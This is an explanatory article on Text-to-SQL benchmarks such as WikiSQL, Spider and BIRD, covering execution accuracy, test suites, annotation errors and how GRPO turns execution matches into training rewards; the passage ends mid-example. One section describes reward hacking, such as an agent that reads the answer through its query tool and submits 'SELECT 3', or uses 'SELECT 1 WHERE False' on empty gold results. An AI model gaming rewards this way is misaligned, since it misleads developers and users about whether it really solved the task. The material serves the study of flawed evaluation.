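# Text-to-SQL benchmarks and how reinforcement learning agents are scored on them

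## From a question to a query, a score and a reward

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for looking things up in a relational database. It lets someone who cannot write SQL find out from a company's records how many customers bought something last month. Most current systems are large language models, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are collections of questions, each with a database and a query that a person wrote as the right answer. Even a clear question can have several equally good queries, as Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs*, so it would be unfair to compare the text of the system's query with the text of the person's. Benchmarks therefore mostly run both queries and compare the results. Developers also use that comparison as the reward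 when they train a model by reinforcement learning, so a fault in it distorts both the published rankings and the models trained with it.

### Tables and queries

A relational database keeps its data in tables with named columns, one row for each thing on record. A small shop might have two. The first lists its customers:

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Lisbon |
| 2 | Ben | Porto |
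| 3 | Chloe | Lisbon |

The second lists their orders:

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 20 |
| 102 | 2 | 35 |
| 103 | 3 | 15 |

The schema describes these tables, their columns and the links between them. In this shop's schema, `id` is a primary key, so no two customers can have the same `id`, and `customer_id` is a foreign key, so every order must contain the `id` of an existing customer.

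A query describes the rows the user wants and leaves the database software to find them. To get the orders from Lisbon, with the name of each buyer:

```sql
SELECT name, amount
FROM orders JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE city = 'Lisbon'
```

The join pairs each order with the customer whose id it contains. The `WHERE` filter keeps only the rows that meet its condition, and `SELECT` picks the columns to show. The result is also a table, with two rows: Ana with 20 and Chloe with 15.

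SQL keeps duplicate rows unless the query removes them. If a `customers` table lists two customers in Lisbon and one in Porto, `SELECT city FROM customers` returns Lisbon twice, while `SELECT DISTINCT city FROM customers` returns each city once. `DISTINCT` is easy to forget, and on many databases omitting it doesn't change the result because the selected rows contain no duplicates.

### One question, several counts

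Suppose the benchmark question is "how many customers bought something?" The annotator writes the gold query, the one that the benchmark treats as correct:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders
```

A model leaves out one word:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(customer_id) FROM orders
```

The model's query counts orders. With one order per customer, it and the gold query both return 3. After Ana places a second order, the gold query still returns 3, but the model's query returns 4.

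Other wrong queries also return 3 on the original tables, and exposing them requires different changes to the data. In the table below, each of the last three columns corresponds to one change to the original shop data. Dan is a new customer.

| Query | Original tables | Ana orders again | Dan registers, buys nothing | Dan registers and buys once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count distinct buyers (gold) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
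| Count orders | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Count rows in `customers` | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| `SELECT 3` | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four queries have an execution match on the original tables, meaning they return the gold result on the database used for grading. Execution accuracy (EX) is the share of a benchmark's questions for which the query has an execution match. Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) used it in *Seq2SQL* for WikiSQL, an early dataset of 80,654 questions over Wikipedia tables. They already acknowledged that a query unrelated to the question can still return the right result.

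What one would like to know is whether the queries are semantically equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every possible database with that schema. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, write the condition as

$$\forall w \in \mathcal{W}: \; [\![q_1]\!]_w = [\![q_2]\!]_w$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the space of all databases and $[\![q]\!]_w$ is the result of query $q$ on database $w$. They say that a database distinguishes two queries if the results on it differ. The shop with Ana's second order distinguishes counting orders from counting buyers, and the original shop does not.

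A wrong query that matches the gold result on the grading database is a lucky query, and accepting it is a false positive. A false negative is the opposite error, where the grader rejects a query that is right. Comparing text produces plenty of those. Here is a query that shares little wording with the gold one:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)
```

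It counts the customers whose id appears among the orders, and it returns the same result as the gold query in every column of the table above and on every database that respects the shop's keys. If the schema did not require each order to point to a real customer, an order with customer id 9 would make their results differ, so whether two queries are equivalent depends on the schema and its rules.

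Text comparison can therefore reject a correct query, while a wrong query can pass if it is run on only one database. If the gold query is right and the rule for comparing results is sound, every equivalent query passes, so execution accuracy is an upper bound on the share of semantically correct answers. Running the queries on several databases lowers that bound towards the true share. Zhong, Yu and Klein used this idea to build test suites for Spider, a widely used benchmark.

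### Why graders run queries instead of proving them equal

No program can decide equivalence for every pair of SQL queries. *Homomorphism Problems in Graph Databases and Automatic Structures* (2025) traces this to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether the formula holds in some finite database. SQL can express such formulas as queries, and a formula holds in no finite database exactly when its query is equivalent to one that never returns a row. A program that decided equivalence could therefore also decide whether any formula holds in some finite database, which Trakhtenbrot proved impossible.

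Deciding whether two queries are equivalent is possible for narrow classes of queries. *Qr-Hint* (2024) lists several, including conjunctive queries, which roughly only combine tables using joins and equality conditions. Even for these the problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow very fast with the size of the query. Benchmark questions require queries well beyond this class. The provers that Zhong, Yu and Klein considered in 2020 could not express sorting or comparisons between decimal numbers.

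Disproving equivalence is much easier, because a single database on which the two queries return different results is enough. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) describes SQLWitness, a tool that looks for such a database by trial. It fills small tables from a short pool of values: 0, 1 and the empty value NULL for whole numbers, plus any constants in the two queries and their neighbours, so a filter such as `age >= 20` adds 19, 20 and 21. It runs both queries on the tables, enlarges the tables, and stops when new data no longer seems to trigger new behaviour. Over 26,665 pairs of queries, it took an average of 0.12 seconds per pair. Every difference it reports is real, but it can miss some differences.

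Running the queries on the actual database software also accounts for differences between systems, which a proof on paper may get wrong. An and Rigger compare `AVG(age)` with `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` for two employees aged 20 and 21. SQLite and PostgreSQL return 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second, because they drop the remainder when they divide whole numbers. MySQL returns 20.5 for both, and SQL Server returns 20 for both.

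Failing to find a database on which two queries give different results does not prove that they are equivalent. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) gives a pair of queries for the names of VIP customers, one that lists each name once and one that lists it once per customer. Their results differ only when two VIPs share a name, so no table with a single row can separate them. Some pairs need far more rows. VeriEQL, a checker that searches all databases up to a fixed number of rows, reported a set of pairs as "checked", but a fifth of them turned out to be inequivalent, two of them only on databases with more than a thousand rows. The paper also proves that for conjunctive queries one can compute how large a database the search must cover to establish equivalence. That guarantee does not extend to SQL in general, so a benchmark that has to grade thousands of arbitrary queries runs them and accepts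 some error.

### From a score to a reward

The simplest way to train a Text-to-SQL model is by imitation, adjusting it until it reproduces gold queries word by word. In 2017, Zhong, Xiong and Socher pointed out that this can penalise correct queries. A filter for males over 18 can put the age or the gender first, but a model trained by imitation is penalised if it doesn't follow the annotator's order. They instead let the model write the filter, ran the query, and gave a reward of +1 for the correct result, −1 for a wrong result and −2 for a query that was not valid SQL. This raised execution accuracy on WikiSQL from 57.1% to 59.4%.

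This approach is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as training on tasks whose outcome a program can check, with a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In Text-to-SQL, this is usually an execution reward, which is 1 if the final query's result matches the gold result and 0 if not.

During training, the model attempts each question several times, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. Within a rollout, the model can send trial queries to the database as tool calls, read the rows that come back, and revise its query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five such turns per rollout. The execution reward depends only on the final query.

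Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common method for turning these rewards into changes in the model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that estimate with the average over a group of rollouts on the same question. With $G$ rollouts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

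$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that output again, and a negative one makes it less likely. Every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) in the output gets the same advantage.

Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the differences from it are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared difference, which is also 0.5. Dividing gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which shrinks them to about ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.)

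If one of the two winning queries counts distinct buyers and the other counts orders, both get +1 on the original shop database. Training then reinforces omitting `DISTINCT` as strongly as including it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what happens inside the update. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts earn a 1, the step on that question is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

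Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in which to change the model to make the rewarded outputs more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the average direction that would make the unrewarded outputs more likely. In the example, the lucky query contributes half of $\bar{s}_+$.

A grader that rejected the lucky query would give rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean would drop to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the correct query would get +1.73 and the lucky one −0.58. The false positive therefore gives the lucky query a bonus instead of a penalty and cuts the correct query's bonus from 1.73 to 1.

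A lucky match does more harm on a question the model can hardly solve. If three rollouts fail and the fourth matches by luck, the lucky query gets an advantage of +1.73. The formula gives a success a larger advantage the rarer it is, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists the extra weight on questions with little variation among the attempts as a known bias of dividing by the standard deviation. If three correct queries and a lucky one all match, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the mistake goes uncorrected.

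Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that does not achieve what the reward was meant to measure. It is one reason developers like checkable rewards. The DeepSeek team, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used fixed rules to grade reasoning tasks because it had found that learned reward models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. Fixed rules can also be hacked. An agent with a query tool can count the buyers, read the answer and submit `SELECT 3`, which computes nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a gold query returns no rows, `SELECT 1 WHERE False` earns full marks for any question. Counting orders instead of buyers is more like an ordinary mistake, but the training algorithm receives the same reward of 1. All of these are false positive rewards, meaning rewards given to queries that are not semantically equivalent to the gold query.

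### Where the score goes wrong

An execution match involves a gold query, a rule for comparing results and a database, and any of them can be at fault.

The gold query may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found an example in the training data of BIRD, another large benchmark, where the question is how many male users posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. The gold query looked for more than 10 likes, and it counted tweets instead of users, so a man with two popular tweets was counted twice. The example that Zhong, Xiong and Socher chose to illustrate WikiSQL has a milder form of the same problem. The question is "How many CFL teams are from York College?", and the gold query counts the rows of a draft table in which the college is York. The result, 2, matches the number of teams only because two different teams drafted one York player each.

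Semantic equivalence doesn't protect against annotation errors, because it takes the gold query as its standard. A model that repeats the annotator's mistake gets full marks, while a model that answers the question correctly loses them. Testing on more databases makes this worse. If the shop's annotator had forgotten `DISTINCT`, a correct query would still pass on the original tables but fail once the grader added the database where Ana orders twice.

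The comparator, the rule that decides whether two result tables match, can be too loose. Suppose the shop needs one city label per customer. The right result is Lisbon, Porto, Lisbon, but a query with a stray `DISTINCT` returns only Lisbon and Porto. A comparator that treats results as sets, as BIRD's does, ignores repeated rows and accepts the shorter result. It also ignores row order, so it accepts a shuffled list when the question asks for the top five products in descending order.

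The usual test can also be too strict. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, mention correct answers that fail because their columns are in a different order or have different names. Some questions also have many correct answers. For "any two papers that Jundu has written", the gold result contains only one of several possible pairs, so Zhu and colleagues had to check instead that the answer has the right size and comes from the full list. How strict the test should be depends on its use. Zeng and colleagues argue that in business software, rejecting a useful query can do more harm than accepting one with a minor flaw. The balance seems different in training, because when a flawed query is accepted, GRPO can teach the model to repeat the flaw.

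Lastly, a wrong query and the correct one may return the same result on the test database, as in the shop with one order per customer. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) asked their agent how many distinct customers bought a grocery product in 2025, and it counted distinct orders. On the database it had explored, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10 and the query earned the full reward. On another copy of the data, the right answer was 12 and the agent's query returned 15. Similarly, a query that omits a required filter for salaries above 50,000 passes if everyone in the test data earns more than that. No comparator can catch these errors, because the results are identical.

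### Right but slow

A query can also be equivalent to the gold query and still be a bad one to run. This version of the shop query is correct on every database that respects the schema:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
       WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id) > 0
```

Run as written, this query goes through the whole orders table once for each customer. That takes an unnoticeable nine row checks with three customers and three orders, but a trillion with a million of each, unless the database has an index or its software finds a faster method. The gold query needs only one pass over the orders. Liu and colleagues list inefficient queries among the open technical problems of Text-to-SQL, since a slow query takes capacity from everyone else who uses the database. The execution reward is 1 for both queries, and BIRD scores run time separately. Speed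 affects an ordinary execution match only through the time limit. Rai and colleagues stop a query after five seconds, so an equivalent query that needs six counts as wrong.

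## Spider and its test suites

WikiSQL, an early dataset of questions over Wikipedia tables, requires very little SQL. Every question concerns a single table, and every gold query picks one column, sometimes applies a function such as `COUNT` or `MAX` to it, and filters the rows. Researchers scored systems on it by string match, which compares the text of the query with that of the gold query, and by execution match, which compares their results. Seq2SQL scored 59.4% on execution match but only 48.3% on string match. The gap includes both correct queries that string match rejected and wrong queries that happened to return the right result, and the two scores don't show how many there were of each. Xu, Liu and Song (2017), in *SQLNet*, added an intermediate metric that converts both queries to a standard form before comparing them. By 2020 the task was nearly solved. *SeqGenSQL* (2020) mentions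 a system with 92% execution accuracy, which discarded any query that returned no rows and tried its next most probable one.

### Databases the model has not seen

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) made the task harder by using queries that often combine several tables and by testing on questions about databases that don't appear in the training data. Eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing and checking 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries for 200 databases, which cover 138 domains such as colleges, clubs and TV shows. The average database has about five tables and nine foreign keys.

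The students avoided vague questions. They would not ask for the most popular class at a university, because "popular" could refer to ratings or to enrolment. They also left out questions that need outside knowledge, which BIRD later included. When several equivalent queries could answer a question, all annotators had to choose the same pattern, because inconsistent answers to similar questions make training harder.

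Most earlier datasets with complex queries had only one database, and each gold query came with four to ten wordings of its question. The same query could therefore appear in both training and testing, and a model could do well by matching a new wording to a query it had memorised. Spider instead assigns each database to only one split. Including six older datasets added for training, it has 146 databases for training, 20 for development and 40 for testing.

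Keeping the training and test databases separate made a large difference to the scores. The system TypeSQL got 33.0% of the test questions right when Yu and colleagues split the questions at random, so that it had already seen other questions about the same databases. With the databases kept apart, it got 8.2%, and the best system they tried got 12.4%.

Spider sorts its questions into four difficulty levels, from easy to extra hard, by counting the components of the gold query. "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" is easy because its gold query uses one table and one filter. A question asking for the average life expectancy in countries where English is not the official language is extra hard because its gold query needs a nested query to find the countries to exclude. The levels measure how complicated the SQL is, so a short, clear question can be extra hard.

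### Exact set match

Spider's first official score, exact set match, compares a predicted query with the gold query without running either. It splits each query into its clauses (`SELECT`, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `ORDER BY`) and the keywords it uses, and treats each clause as a set of parts. For example, `SELECT avg(col1), max(col2), min(col1)` becomes the set of pairs (avg, col1), (max, col2) and (min, col1), so column order doesn't matter. The predicted query is correct only if every one of its sets equals the gold query's.

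Spider's exact-match score ignores constants, so `cylinders > 4` and `cylinders > 8` count as the same condition. Yu and colleagues thought that systems in 2018 were too weak to make testing constants worthwhile, and that a user could supply them anyway. They also acknowledged that the score would reject correct queries structured differently from the reference query.

Here is one such pair from Spider. The first query is the gold one:

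```sql
SELECT transcript_date FROM transcripts
ORDER BY transcript_date DESC LIMIT 1

SELECT MAX(transcript_date) FROM transcripts
```

Both queries find the latest date. The gold query sorts the dates and keeps the first, while the other applies a function to the column, so their `SELECT` and `ORDER BY` sets differ and exact set match rejects the second query. On an empty table, however, the gold query returns no rows and the other returns one row containing NULL. In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) propose a replacement score that rewrites queries by fixed rules before comparing them, and their rule for this case applies only if the table is not empty.

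Exact set match can also be too lenient, partly because of its implementation. Ascoli and colleagues found that the script never compares join conditions, so it accepts a query that joins dogs to breeds by comparing a breed code with a breed name. It also treats `LIMIT 2` and `LIMIT 1` as equal. It detects a missing `DISTINCT` only inside a function such as `COUNT`, and only with an optional check that is turned off for published Spider results.

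Zhong, Yu and Klein, whose test suites came up in the previous section, describe the missing join check as an accident, and they fixed the omission for their own study. Their adapted score still accepts some wrong queries because it ignores which table a selected column comes from. In one example, the gold query joins a table of teaching assignments, T1, to courses, T2, and teachers, T3, and selects `T3.name` and `T2.course`. A model's query used the assignments table for the teacher's name, selecting `T1.name` instead of `T3.name`, and the adapted score still marked it correct.

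### How a test suite is built

To catch lucky queries, Zhong and colleagues wanted several databases for each gold query, few enough to run quickly and varied enough to expose most mistakes. They illustrate the method with this gold query, which finds people aged 34 or over whose name contains "Alice":

```sql
SELECT name FROM people
WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

A program first generates random databases that fit the schema. For example, if each person's home state has to appear in a table of states, the program fills in that table first and draws each person's state from it. Most other values are random, with numbers anywhere between $-2^{63}$ and $2^{63}$. If the gold query includes the name Alice and the age 34, hardly anyone in the random data would have that name or be close to that age, so the program also adds the query's constants and close variants of them, such as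 "aAlicegg" and 35.

The program also generates slightly altered versions of the gold query, which the paper calls neighbour queries. Each has one change, such as a different number, string, column or comparison sign, or a missing part. Two changes could cancel out. For example, changing `age > 33` to `age >= 34` alters both the sign and the number but still selects the same whole-number ages. A gold query in Spider has 94 neighbours on average.

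Suppose one of the random databases contains these four people from the paper's example: Alice, aged 34; aAlicegg, 35; qwertyasdf, 24601; and gg-no-re, 33. The gold query and some possible neighbours return:

| Query | Result | Differs from gold? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Alice, aAlicegg | |
| `age > 34` | aAlicegg | yes |
| `LIKE '%Bob%'` | nothing | yes |
| No condition on the name | Alice, aAlicegg, qwertyasdf | yes |
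| `age >= 33` | Alice, aAlicegg | no |
| No condition on the age | Alice, aAlicegg | no |

This database separates three of the neighbours from the gold query. Separating the other two requires a 33-year-old Alice, and the only 33-year-old here has another name. The program checks the random databases in turn and keeps one only if it separates a neighbour that no database kept so far separates. A later database with a 33-year-old Alice would separate both remaining neighbours, so the program would keep it.

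In symbols, if $N_g$ is the set of neighbours of the gold query $g$, the program is looking for a small suite $S_g$ such that

$$\forall q \in N_g \;\; \exists w \in S_g : \; [\![g]\!]_w \neq [\![q]\!]_w$$

Going through the databases one by one doesn't guarantee the smallest possible suite, but it produced an average of 42 databases per question. Test-suite accuracy (TS) counts a model's query as correct if it returns the same result as the gold query on every database in the suite. Running every gold query of the development set on its suite takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

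The original databases fail to distinguish 5% of the neighbours (slightly altered copies of the gold query) from the gold query. With 1,000 random databases per schema, less than 1% remain undistinguished, and most of those are equivalent to the gold query. For example, when a query counts the rows in each group, `> 1` and `!= 1` mean the same because no group has fewer than one row. Another case exposed an annotation error, where the gold query asked for cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. No number satisfies that condition, so changing the second number made no difference. A few real differences also go undetected. For example, only a database with a dog of exactly the average age can distinguish a query for dogs younger than average from one for dogs no older than average.

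A test suite is built to check the conditions in the gold query, so it can miss conditions that a model adds. When Zhong and colleagues checked about 200,000 predicted queries on WikiSQL, they found one that their suite wrongly accepted. The gold query selected the maximum of a column, and the model had added the condition that the column be above 10. That changes the answer only if the maximum is 10 or less, which never happened in the random data. They note that someone could write such queries on purpose, and recommend checking again once researchers start to optimise for the score. Training a model with a test suite as its reward would be one way to optimise for it.

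The suites can also reject a query that any user would accept. In a database of basketball results, a column recording whether team A won should always agree with the two scores. A randomly generated database may record a win for A even though A has the lower score. A query that compares the scores then fails if the gold query reads the win column.

### How often the older scores are wrong

Zhong and colleagues re-evaluated 21 systems submitted to Spider's leaderboard, using test-suite accuracy as the standard. They used the adapted exact set match with the repaired join check. Because that score ignores constants, they let the models use the gold query's constants in the test suites. The table gives the average percentage of questions on which each older score was wrong.

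| Difficulty | Exact set match rejects a correct query | Exact set match accepts a wrong query | Original database accepts a wrong query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 1.9 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Hard | 4.4 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| Extra hard | 3.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| All | 2.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

A manual check of the first column covered 100 randomly chosen queries that exact set match had rejected and the test suite had accepted. All 100 were equivalent to the gold query.

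Individual systems varied widely around these averages. For the worst-affected system, exact set match rejected correct queries on 8.1% of all questions and 12.1% of the hard ones. One system with a test-suite accuracy of 61% lost about eight points this way and ranked behind five weaker systems.

The official script, with its join bug, ranked systems much less accurately than the repaired one. Kendall's τ measures how far two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Exact set match had a τ of 0.91 with test-suite accuracy when computed by the repaired script, but 0.40 when computed by the official one, which put roughly three in ten pairs of systems in the wrong order. Execution accuracy on the original databases had a τ of 0.98 with test-suite accuracy. It scored every system too high, but by similar amounts, so the order hardly changed except on the extra hard questions,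 where τ fell to 0.82.

### Correct queries that still fail

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the gold query is correct. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*. They used the 1,034 development questions and two leading systems: their own DIN-SQL, which prompts GPT-4, and T5-large with PICARD, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. On 102 questions, both systems failed under test-suite accuracy, which Spider's leaderboard simply calls execution accuracy. For each of these questions, two annotators judged the gold query and both systems' queries without knowing which was which.

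The annotators judged 81.6% of DIN-SQL's queries correct, 25.5% of the T5 system's, and 67.3% of the gold queries. They still disagreed on four questions after reading each other's reasons, and the percentages are consistent with 80, 25 and 66 correct queries out of the other 98. If those judgements are right, the benchmark had scored DIN-SQL nearly eight points too low by marking correct queries as wrong.

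Pourreza and Rafiei did the annotation themselves, so they were grading their own system, although the blind labelling gives some protection. They judged a third of the gold queries they examined to be wrong, but this isn't an estimate for Spider as a whole. They examined only questions that two good systems had failed, and a faulty gold query is one of the most likely reasons for both to fail.

Some of the failures come from questions with two reasonable readings. One question asks for the names of car makers with more than three models, and the database has both a short name, Ford, and a full one, Ford Motor Company. The gold query returns the short names, so a query that returns the full ones fails. Ties are a more common problem. If two students in the test data share the highest grade, a gold query ending in `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them, so a query that returns both fails.

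Pourreza and Rafiei measured the effect of ties by rewriting 206 gold queries in the development set, mostly so that they return every tied row. They then submitted the whole set, including the 828 unchanged queries, as if a model had written it. The set scored 92.3% on execution accuracy and 81.6% on exact set match. A system that handled every tie sensibly and made no other mistakes could therefore still lose almost eight points of execution accuracy.

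The random databases in a test suite also contain odd cases that the original data lack. Spider's example of a medium-difficulty question asks how many concerts there are for each stadium. The gold query joins concerts to stadiums, so a stadium without concerts doesn't appear in its result. A query that lists such stadiums with a count of 0 answers the question at least as well, but it fails on any database that contains a stadium without concerts.

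### Eight systems graded again

Before training with hidden databases, Rai and colleagues (2026) used the test suites to regrade the predictions of eight published systems on the development set. The predictions came from Ascoli and colleagues. Of the answers that passed on the original database, between 8.1% and 14.9% failed on at least one database in the test suite.

The system listed as Claude has the highest share, with an execution accuracy of 80.6% and a test-suite accuracy of 68.6%. Graphix has the lowest, with 79.9% and 73.4%. Claude is slightly ahead of Graphix on the original databases but almost five points behind on the test suites. The other six, from highest to lowest share, are C3, DIN-SQL, GPT4Turbo, DAIL-SQL, RASAT with PICARD, and RESDSQL.

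These percentages are shares of the passing answers, so they look larger than the 6.5% in the table above, which is a share of all questions. Measured over all questions, the eight systems lose 6.4 to 12.0 points. The comparison with 2020 is still rough, because these systems had to get the constants right themselves.

Rai and colleagues describe the shares as upper bounds on lucky queries, since some answers fail because of ties or ambiguous gold queries. These failures may affect some systems more than others. The three systems with the lowest shares, Graphix, RESDSQL and RASAT, are fine-tuned models, and Pourreza and Rafiei found that their fine-tuned system made the same kinds of mistakes with ties and grouping as the gold queries. A model that has learned the annotators' habits will also match the gold queries' results on the random databases. Part of Claude's larger loss could therefore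 come from reasonable queries that treat ties differently. Neither study separates these queries from the lucky ones.

### What a high score on Spider means now

The best execution accuracy on Spider's hidden test set rose from 53.5% in May 2020 to 85.3% in March 2023, according to Pourreza and Rafiei. Their results on the development set suggest that much of the remaining gap to 100% came from the gold queries, which left little room to measure further progress. The systems they regraded don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do, because several of them run on GPT-4 or the older T5. Spider is still hard for small models. The 3.35-billion-parameter model that Rai and colleagues trained began with a test-suite accuracy of 12.6%.

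A high score may also come from memorization. Spider keeps its test databases out of its own training set, but this does not stop a language model from seeing Spider data when it is pretrained on much of the web. The development questions and their gold queries have been public for years. Many of the databases also came from public material, about 70 from courses, tutorials, textbooks and online files, and 90 from Wikipedia tables by way of WikiSQL. Rai and colleagues list as a limitation that Spider may be in their model's pretraining data, but they did not test whether it is. If it was, the model's starting score of 12.6% suggests that it memorized little of it. A larger model could memorize more, and a test suite would not reveal this, because a gold query reproduced word for word returns the gold result on every database.

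## BIRD and its efficiency scores

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's, questions that require outside knowledge, and a score for query speed. Spider's annotators left out such questions, and most of its databases are so small that even an inefficient query finishes immediately. In 2023, GPT-4 answered 54.89% of BIRD's hidden test questions correctly, when the best score on Spider was 85.3%.

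### Large and untidy databases

BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases. The databases take up 33.4 GB and cover 37 fields, such as health care, sport and blockchain. About a third of them come from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and almost half come from a research collection in Prague. BIRD's developers built the rest from open tables. An average database has 7.3 tables and 549,000 rows, compared with 5.1 tables and 2,000 rows in Spider.

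| Split | Questions | Databases | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 9,428 | 69 | yes |
| Development | 1,534 | 11 | yes |
| Test | 1,789 | 15 | no |

The BIRD team designed its own test databases from real tables so that language models would not have seen them during pretraining. Developers submit their systems and the team runs the test, so the gold queries also stay hidden.

The data often keep the untidy format of their source. In one database, salaries are text with a "US$" in front and commas between the thousands. A query for the average salary has to remove both before it converts the text to a number:

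```sql
SELECT AVG(CAST(REPLACE(REPLACE(salary, 'US$', ''), ',', '') AS REAL))
FROM employees
```

BIRD uses SQLite, database software that reads text starting with letters as 0, so without the cleaning the average salary comes out as 0. A model that sees only the table and column names can't know that the salaries need cleaning.

Spider's difficulty levels depend only on the SQL. BIRD's annotators instead rated each item from 1 to 3 on how hard the question is to understand, how much outside knowledge it needs, how complex the data are and how complex the SQL is. The team then labelled 30% of the items simple, 60% moderate and 10% challenging.

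### Evidence

Each question comes with evidence, a short note giving the outside knowledge needed to write the query. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of knowledge, and a question can need more than one.

| Kind of knowledge | Wording in a question | What the gold query uses | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of stored values | weekly issuance accounts | `frequency = 'POPLATEK TYDNE'` | 70.1% |
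| Calculation | percentage owned by an elder user | posts by users over 65, times 100, divided by all posts | 24.5% |
| Knowledge of the field | hematocrit above the normal range | `HCT > 52` | 23.6% |
| Synonyms | women | `gender = 'F'` | 7.2% |

Evidence raised GPT-4's score on the test set from 34.88% to 54.89%, and the human score from 72.37% to 92.96%. A year later, IBM's ExSL system still scored much higher with evidence (67.86%) than without it (57.13%).

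Models can also misuse the notes. Li and colleagues sorted 500 of ChatGPT's errors and found that 17.6% came from misreading the notes. In one case the model copied the formula `DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent))` into its query, although SQLite has no `DIVIDE` function. Most of the other errors came from using the wrong tables and columns (41.6%) or misunderstanding what the database contains (40.8%).

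The evidence specifies which interpretation the annotator chose. One analyst might call a user "elder" from the age of 60 and another from 65, and without the evidence the grader would mark one of them wrong. The evidence makes grading fairer, but it also makes the task easier than it would be in a company, where questions come without notes on which column and value the query needs.

### The annotators and the human score

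Eleven native English speakers wrote the questions, and a separate group of database engineers and students wrote the SQL. To qualify, a SQL annotator had to get at least nine of ten trial questions right. For each question, two annotators independently wrote a query, a procedure that Li and colleagues call double-blind. If both queries returned the same result, the experts picked the better and more efficient one as the gold query. If the results differed, the annotators and experts discussed the question until they agreed.

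Li and colleagues argue that two skilled people are unlikely to get the same wrong result on a large database. That is plausible for slips such as a mistyped number, but less so for misunderstandings. Both annotators read the same question and column descriptions, so if a description is wrong, they can make the same mistake and agree. A later audit found annotation errors in about half of the development questions it checked.

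The experts also checked that every gold query returned something, and changed the question if it did not. If a gold query returned nothing, any other query that returned nothing would be marked correct.

The human score of 92.96% is the share of test questions that the same annotators answered correctly on their first attempt. The team divided the questions into ten batches. The annotators learned from the first eight, which became the training and development sets, as experts corrected their mistakes. They answered the last two, which became the test set, without help. Afterwards they went through the test questions again with the double-blind procedure and the experts to produce the gold queries.

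The score therefore measures how often trained annotators' first answers agreed with the answers they and the experts later settled on. The annotators had already learned BIRD's conventions from thousands of questions, and they helped write the answer key. An equally skilled outside analyst would probably score lower, even with reasonable queries.

### Comparing results as sets

BIRD's comparator turns each result into a set of rows and accepts the model's query if the two sets are equal. It therefore ignores repeated rows and row order, but not the order of values within a row.

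Li and colleagues chose to compare query results as sets because the annotators disagreed about duplicates. Some thought that a list of names or cities should never repeat a value, while others added `DISTINCT` only if the question said "different" or something similar. Comparing sets ignores duplicates, so both approaches are accepted.

Suppose Ana has placed a second order in the small shop from the earlier examples, so that its three customers have four orders between them. The question is which customers have placed an order. The gold query looks up the customers whose id appears among the orders, and returns each name once. A model joins the tables instead:

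```sql
SELECT name
FROM customers JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
```

This query lists Ana twice but still passes, because the comparator ignores repeated rows in the final result. It ignores them only there. If the question is how many customers placed an order, a query that counts the rows of this join returns 4 instead of 3 and fails.

Row order matters when someone asks for the top five students by math score in descending order. The gold query sorts the students and keeps five:

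```sql
SELECT name FROM students ORDER BY math DESC LIMIT 5
```

A model finds the right five students but lists the weakest of them first:

```sql
SELECT name FROM (
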